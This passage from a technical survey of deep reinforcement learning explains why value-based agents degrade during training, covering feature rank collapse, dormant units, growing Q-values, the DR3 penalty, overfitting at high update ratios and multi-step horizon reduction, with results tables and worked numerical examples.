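Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues at DeepMind used the same 99% measure in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (2022) to test whether the association between rank and performance holds more widely. With one algorithm, a small batch size and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank did better on Atari. When the researchers added other models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and in places almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features had excellent scores, and some with high rank played badly.

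The effective rank depended heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. DQN normally uses ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Researchers call a ReLU unit dead if it outputs zero on every example, because it then receives no gradient and can stop learning. If 450 of 512 units are dead, the effective rank can't exceed 62. The tanh function, which varies smoothly between −1 and 1, largely avoids this problem. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67 on average but didn't reliably improve performance.

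The team compared agents above and below various rank thresholds on two games, across 256 configurations. The table gives the difference in normalized score, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant benefit of higher rank.

| Game and activation | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix, ReLU | 0.079* | 0.089* | 0.112* | 0.110* |
| Asterix, tanh | −0.014 | 0.009 | −0.005 | 0.020* |
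| Gravitar, ReLU | 1.654* | 1.146* | 1.105* | 1.688* |
| Gravitar, tanh | 0.028 | 0.185* | 0.242* | 0.054 |

These figures come from comparing agents by the rank they ended up with, since nobody can set a network's rank directly. A third factor, such as dead units, could still lower both rank and score, although Gulcehre and colleagues call the figures treatment effects.

The same rank can also indicate different things at different stages of training. The researchers identify three phases in offline DQN training with ReLU networks. In the first, the rank drops sharply within a few updates while the agent learns simple behaviour, and performance doesn't suffer. In the second, the rank rises and levels off as returns improve. In the third, which doesn't always occur, the rank collapses again, sometimes to 1, and performance often collapses too. A very low learning rate can keep an agent in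 the first phase, and a very high one can move it quickly to the third, so either can produce a low final rank.

Other experiments raised the rank without fixing the agent's performance. A strong auxiliary loss, which trained the network to recognize altered versions of the same image, prevented the collapse but made the agent play worse. In another test, the team copied a partly trained agent and kept training the copy on games played by the frozen original. When the copy was trained to predict observed returns, its rank rose but its performance still fell, though usually less than with Q-learning.

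Imitation learning, which doesn't use bootstrapping, also lost rank at high learning rates, so bootstrapping isn't necessary for a collapse. TD learning did collapse at lower learning rates, however. The original association still holds for DQN with ReLU and long offline training, which is close to the setting where Kumar and colleagues found it. Online, even a plain DQN doesn't always lose rank. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a DQN agent's effective rank on a simplified version of Breakout rose from about 107 to 119 out of 128.

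### Dormant units

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined inactive units directly. They divide a unit's average absolute activation by the average for its layer, and call the unit dormant if the ratio is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and a layer average of 2, a unit is dormant if it averages 0.2 or less. With a threshold of zero, only units that never activate are dormant.

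The share of dormant units rose throughout DQN training, and rose faster with more updates per step. It also rose offline, where the data never change, but fell when the researchers replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones. In an image classifier, the number of dormant units fell with fixed labels and jumped each time the researchers shuffled the labels. Changing targets can therefore make units dormant even without bootstrapping. This differs from the gridworld result above, in which changing targets did not cause much rank loss, but shuffling labels changes the targets far more drastically than a gradually improving policy does.

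Removing dormant units during training did not hurt the agent's performance, so they contributed little to its current behaviour. But a network with many dormant units had trouble learning something new. When the researchers trained one to copy a better agent, its performance got worse, while a freshly initialized network steadily improved.

Their remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero. On 17 Atari games, it prevented DQN from collapsing at high update-to-data ratios. However, *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) finds that in modern architectures, a unit's activation is often a poor guide to how much the unit can still learn, and ReDo is less effective.

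### Growing value estimates

A network can also fail because its Q-values grow without limit, as in the earlier two-feature example. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, tried to separate this failure from the loss of feature rank. They did 612 training runs on five simulated robots, mostly with SAC, at update-to-data ratios from 2 to 16. Their critics had two hidden layers of 2,048 units each, and most did not use normalization, which keeps activations in a stable range. The software stopped a run and labeled it divergent if the critic's loss passed $10^8$ or the magnitude of its average Q-value passed $10^6$.

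On HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet no run diverged. At a ratio of 16, the Q-values stayed in the hundreds and returns kept rising through 60,000 steps. The dormant units may still have reduced performance. When the researchers periodically reset the critic, the agent finished with a higher return in all six paired comparisons, with a median of 1,229 against 506 without resets.

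On Walker2d and Ant at a ratio of 4, some runs diverged within 80,000 steps while others, identical except for the random seed, did not. The team used these runs to test whether early Q-value growth predicts divergence, measuring how fast the logarithm of the average Q-value's magnitude grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000. In pairs where it was known which run diverged first, it was the one with faster early growth 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. At step 15,000, the Q-values of runs that later diverged were typically still less than a hundredth of the size they had reached when the software stopped the runs.

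The researchers also checked how well different measurements at step 15,000 predicted which runs would diverge. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0.5 means chance.

| Measurement | Walker2d (31 of 64 diverged) | Ant (11 of 32 diverged) |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth of Q-values | 0.780 | 0.978 |
| Fall in rank after learning starts | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.381 | 0.372 |

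Dormancy did not give useful warning of degradation. The team's fitting method pushes the scores of uninformative measurements below 0.5, but even without fitting, dormancy scored only 0.530 on Walker2d and 0.431 on Ant. The fall in rank, however, worked about as well as a warning as the growth of the Q-values, which complicates the paper's title. HalfCheetah critics lost most of their rank as learning began, from a median of about 415 to 120 in one set of runs, and lost little afterwards. The HalfCheetah results show that an agent can survive that early drop. The later decline, which more closely resembles the one Kumar and colleagues described, appeared at about the same time as the growth in Q-values, so the experiments don't show which of the two matters.

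The two papers' rank figures are also not comparable, because Bu and colleagues use a different measure, from 2007. It scales the singular values to sum to 1, computes their entropy $H$ and takes $e^H$ as the rank. For a matrix with one singular value of 100 and a hundred of 0.1, the 99% rule gives a rank of 90, while the entropy measure gives about 2.

In 32 paired runs on Walker2d, 17 runs diverged without layer normalization, which rescales each layer's activations, and none diverged with it. But layer normalization reduced value growth, rank loss and dormancy all at once, so this result doesn't isolate the cause either. In pairs where neither run diverged, the normalized critic's median return was only about a third of the unnormalized critic's.

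The warning signal may not apply far beyond this setup. With TD3, it predicted divergence no better than chance. With SAC on Walker2d, none of the 24 runs using standard networks (256 units per layer) and smaller batches diverged in 40,000 steps, even at a ratio of 16.

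## Unseen actions and overfitting as causes of degradation

The 2020 paper on feature rank attributed the degradation to bootstrapping in general. A year later, *DR3* traced it to one part of bootstrapping, the use of next actions that are missing from the dataset. Kumar and colleagues trained value networks on 1% of the recorded DQN experience from two Atari games, using four kinds of target. During training, they tracked the dot product of the features of consecutive state-action pairs, $\phi(s,a)\cdot\phi(s',a')$, which grows when the feature vectors get longer or point in more similar directions.

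| Method | What the target uses | Feature dot products |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised regression | The return observed in the data | Low and flat |
| Offline SARSA | The value of the next action recorded in the data | Low and flat |
| TD-learning | The average value of the actions the data-collecting policy might take next | Keep rising |
| Q-learning | The value of the highest-valued next action | Keep rising |

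The researchers call this rise feature co-adaptation, and no term in the TD loss encourages it. Runaway Q-values don't explain it, because the dot products were still climbing after the average Q-value had levelled off. The Q-values learned with TD did eventually become unstable, however.

Offline SARSA and TD-learning both bootstrap and estimate the value of the same policy. The only difference is that TD-learning's targets include actions that the policy could have taken but didn't take in this dataset. Bootstrapping alone therefore can't cause co-adaptation. The 2020 paper had compared bootstrapping with regression on observed returns, which removes both bootstrapping and unseen actions. The newer comparison separates the two, but it covers only two Atari games and two gridworlds. It also measures dot products rather than rank, so it doesn't show whether offline SARSA avoids rank loss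 too.

### The implicit regularizer of TD learning

To predict which of the many possible solutions training settles on, Kumar and colleagues extended a theory of implicit regularization from supervised learning, which models training as gradient steps plus random noise. In directions where a change to the weights would raise the loss, the gradient pulls the weights back. In the remaining directions the loss is flat, and the noise gradually moves the weights towards solutions with a low value of a second quantity, the implicit regularizer. For TD learning, its simplest form is

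$$R_{\text{TD}} = \sum_i \left( \lVert \nabla Q(s_i,a_i) \rVert^2 - \gamma\, \nabla Q(s_i,a_i) \cdot \nabla Q(s'_i,a'_i) \right).$$

The gradient $\nabla Q$ lists how much the Q-value changes when each weight changes. The first term, which also appears in supervised learning, favours solutions whose predictions barely change when the weights do. The second term appears only in TD learning and has a minus sign, so a larger dot product between the gradients at consecutive pairs lowers $R_{\text{TD}}$. For the final layer's weights, the gradient is the feature vector, so this term favours the growth in dot products that the team observed.

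If every next pair in the targets is also a training example, the first term counteracts the second. Suppose two state-action pairs have single features of 1 and 3, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the dataset contains both pairs and each follows the other, the final-layer part of the regularizer is $(1 + 9) - 0.99 \times (3 + 3) = 4.06$. Doubling both features raises it to 16.24, so training favours smaller features. Now suppose the pair with feature 3 appears only in a target. Its square drops out of the first term, leaving $1 - 0.99 \times 3 = -1.97$. Doubling both features now lowers the total to −7.88, so training favours larger features.

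The theorem behind this formula applies to weights that already fit every target exactly, in a network with far more weights than data points. It assumes a small learning rate and Gaussian noise that acts in the same directions as the training updates. The simple form above also requires the noise that builds up in the weights to be equally strong in all directions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true noise in practice. The theorem shows which solutions are stable, but not how quickly training leaves an unstable one.

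They tested its main prediction by starting DQN and CQL from a network that already played well and had small dot products. Further training raised the dot products and lowered the scores straight away, even though the training loss stayed small. On the game Asterix, CQL's score dropped from 5,000 to about 2,000.

### How co-adaptation can prevent convergence

Kumar and colleagues also prove that TD learning with fixed features can't converge if

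$$\sum \phi(s,a)\cdot\phi(s',a') \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \sum \lVert \phi(s,a) \rVert^2.$$

With one transition and one feature, the reason is easy to see. Let the current feature be 1, the reward 1 and the discount 0.99. If the next feature is 1.1, a weight $w$ gives a TD error of

$$1 + 0.99 \times 1.1\,w - w = 1 + 0.089\,w.$$

Each update raises $w$, which makes the error larger, so the values grow forever. If the next feature is 0.9, the error is $1 - 0.109\,w$, which shrinks as $w$ rises, and the weight settles at about 9.2. The values diverge if 0.99 times the next feature is larger than the current feature, and settle if it is smaller.

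When every next pair is also a training example, the sum of the dot products can't exceed the sum of the squares, so the condition for divergence never holds. That limit doesn't apply when the next pairs include unseen actions. But real networks change their features as they train, and most of the Atari agents got worse while their average Q-values were steady, so this kind of divergence can't be the whole explanation.

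### The DR3 penalty

The remedy adds the unwanted term back to the training loss $L$ with the opposite sign:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L + c_0 \sum_i \phi(s_i,a_i)\cdot\phi(s'_i,a'_i).$$

This approximation uses only the final layer's gradients, because computing dot products over all the weights is slow. A more faithful version, which modelled the noise explicitly, took about eight days per run and gave almost identical learning curves on four of five games.

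The table shows scores on 17 Atari games, averaged over all of training, so an agent that peaks and then declines scores lower. The 1% and 5% datasets are random samples of a DQN agent's experience, while the 10% dataset contains only its earliest, weakest play.

| Data | CQL | CQL + DR3 | REM | REM + DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
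| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

On the 5% data, REM finished training with a score of 3.9 alone and 74.8 with DR3. Adding DR3 to CQL raised the final score only from 89.6 to 100.2, with overlapping confidence intervals, and the effect varied between games. CQL's score roughly doubled on Demon Attack, from 4,056 to 8,517, but fell from 1,898 to 786 on Beam Rider. The team chose $c_0$ using five games that also count towards the overall averages.

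In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, the team trained CQL nine times as long as usual at a higher learning rate. After 3 million steps, its score on one medium-sized maze was 16 without the DR3 penalty and 71 with it. On a large maze, the score was 0 without the penalty and 28 with it. The team also tested DR3 on a robot arm that learned from camera images to take an object out of a drawer when an obstacle or another drawer blocked the way. With DR3, the arm learned faster and did better on average when trained on 5% or 25% of the original data.

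DR3 slowed the degradation, but Atari scores still fell from their peak. In the test that started from a good Asterix player, the score for CQL with DR3 fell from 5,000 to about 4,300.

The gains don't show that the theory is right in detail, because the penalty can also work by shrinking the features. On Atari, consecutive feature vectors pointed in almost the same direction whether or not an agent was getting worse. On a simulated hopping robot, their directions drifted apart while the dot products rose, so the vectors must have been getting longer. Effective rank explains the results less well, because REM's features had a high rank to begin with and DR3 lowered it while improving the scores.

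### From the penalty to normalization

The lab soon replaced the penalty with a simpler method. In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022), researchers from Berkeley and Google trained a single CQL network on 40 Atari games. They rescaled each feature vector to length 1 because DR3 would have added another coefficient to tune. The dot product of two such vectors is at most 1, while the condition for non-convergence requires an average of at least $1/\gamma$, or about 1.01 with a discount of 0.99. Normalization therefore rules out that condition, though consecutive features can still point in the same direction.

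In a smaller test on six games, normalization raised the median score from 50.9% to 78.0% of human level with the smallest network, and from 80.4% to 98.0% with the largest. The paper doesn't compare normalization directly with the DR3 penalty.

Changing the loss mattered even more. The team trained the network to predict a probability for each of many possible returns instead of a single number, using cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, instead of squared error. With the larger of two networks, the median score over 40 games rose from 59.5% to 98.9%. The researchers suggest that squared error works less well because Q-values span different ranges in different games. *Stop Regressing* (2024) also found that as networks grew, performance kept improving more reliably with a classification loss than with squared error.

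With these changes and a suitable architecture, larger networks did better. The agent reached 77.8% of human performance after training on data that averaged 51%. The team had the resources for only one run of each main experiment.

### Overfitting as a rival explanation

Making many updates per step of new experience can hurt performance even when features are normalized. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, studied SAC agents with update-to-data ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20. The agents' features had length 1, so the dot products could not grow without limit. Higher ratios still hurt performance on most tasks, especially one in which a simulated fish swims to a target.

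The team tested three common explanations:

- **Poor exploration.** An agent that trains too hard might collect worse data. The researchers recorded the experience of one successful agent and fed it to all the others in the original order. High ratios still did worse.
- **Changing data.** They shuffled the recorded experience before feeding it in, so that its distribution stayed constant during training. The problem remained. This test doesn't cover changes in the targets, which continue to move as the network learns.
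- **Overestimated actions.** They compared the Q-values of the policy's chosen actions with those of the recorded actions. On some tasks the gap grew as performance fell, but on the fish task it stayed about the same.

The last test looks for inflated values, so it doesn't rule out the subtler effect of unseen actions that *DR3* describes.

The researchers then measured the TD error on transitions held out from training. On most tasks, higher ratios led to higher held-out error and worse performance. To compare this measurement with others, they used each one to choose among the four ratios. The table shows the average rank of the chosen agent, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

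| Measurement used to choose | Fish task | Seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value gap between chosen and recorded actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| Q-value error relative to actual returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| TD error on training data | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| TD error on held-out data | 1.36 | 1.61 |

Held-out error is clearly the best guide on the fish task, which Li and colleagues chose for detailed study because high ratios did the most damage there. Across all seven tasks, its lead is only about 0.09, with standard errors of about 0.05. They call high held-out error "the main culprit" in the abstract but are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they accept that the measurement can't prove overfitting, because the targets depend on the network, and that unseen actions may contribute to the error.

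If held-out error is a useful guide, an agent could use it to choose its own regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting). This would help because no single technique works well on every task. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, did well on one group of tasks and poorly on another.

The team's method, AVTD, trains five agents with different regularization on a shared replay memory. At each step, the agent with the lowest held-out error usually chooses the action, but 10% of the time a randomly selected agent does. Sharing the memory matters because, with separate memories, an agent that never finds any reward can predict zero everywhere and have almost no TD error.

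On 13 simulated control tasks, AVTD had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best fixed choice. Choosing by the Q-value gap instead gave a rank of 4.96. When the team selected agents by training error on the fish task, they repeatedly got the agent that overfitted most. AVTD requires training five agents at once, and it failed to find the best option on a two-link pendulum swing-up task.

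### Adjusting batch size and learning rate

By 2025 the lab was treating overfitting as something that well-chosen settings could control. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found that the best batch size $B$ falls as the update-to-data ratio $\sigma$ rises, following a power law:

$$B \approx \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from small experiments. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the ratio would halve the best batch size. With smaller batches, the network trains on each transition fewer times, and held-out tests confirmed that this reduces overfitting. The best learning rate follows a similar law. The researchers explain this by plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes less able to fit new targets. High learning rates make the weights larger, which earlier work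 had linked to this problem.

With both settings adjusted, agents needed less experience to reach a given score at a higher ratio, and small experiments predicted this reduction in larger ones. The study covered 12 online tasks and fairly small networks, so it doesn't show that the same rules prevent degradation offline. Rybkin and colleagues list layer normalization, classification losses and feature normalization among the ways to stabilize training with large networks or high ratios, and cite *DR3* for feature normalization.

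*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds that the largest batch size that works well increases with network size and decreases as the ratio of updates to data rises. The effect of network size fits the lab's 2019 finding that bootstrapping causes fewer problems in large networks.

### Errors that build up over long tasks

A low TD error doesn't guarantee accurate values. Park, Frans and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated combination lock in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). The agent must choose the correct action out of two in each of up to 4,096 states, and a mistake sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary DQN, which bootstraps after every step, with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before bootstrapping. The two had similar TD errors, but ordinary DQN's Q-values were much less accurate, especially in states far from the goal.

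For example, if each bootstrapped target is too high by 0.01 and the goal is 512 steps away, then with no discounting the errors can add up to 5.12 over 512 one-step targets, but only 0.08 over eight 64-step targets. The dataset covered every state and action evenly, so unseen actions can't explain the difference. Larger networks and lower learning rates gave little or no improvement.

The team then tested offline algorithms on four difficult robot tasks with up to a billion transitions each, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Three standard offline RL algorithms and an imitation method often stopped improving well below full success, and none could handle the task of moving eight cubes. Networks with up to 591 million weights helped on some tasks but not enough, and performance occasionally fell during training. Using multi-step targets, with no other change to the network or training objective,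 substantially improved a version of SAC on many tasks. This is good evidence that the number of bootstrapping steps matters.

The researchers' method, SHARSA, was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks. It picks a subgoal several steps ahead and uses a second policy to reach it. It learns the values of subgoals with SARSA, so its targets use only subgoals recorded in the data. Park and colleagues chose SARSA for its simplicity, but it also avoids the out-of-sample targets that *DR3* warns about. SHARSA's success therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from a shorter horizon and how much from using recorded data.

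Multi-step targets include whatever actions the data-collecting policy took, even bad ones. To address this, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, extend a target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives sampled from a policy that imitates the data. Otherwise they bootstrap immediately. On long robot tasks, their method outperformed earlier ways of shortening the horizon.

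*GTRL* (2026) builds on an approach that estimates the value of a long route by joining estimates for its two halves. Ordinary TD learning carries information back one step per update, so a goal 1,024 steps away takes about 1,024 rounds of updates, while joining halves can take as few as 10. But selecting midpoints with a learned Q-function tends to favor those whose values it overestimates, and each joined estimate contains the errors of both halves.
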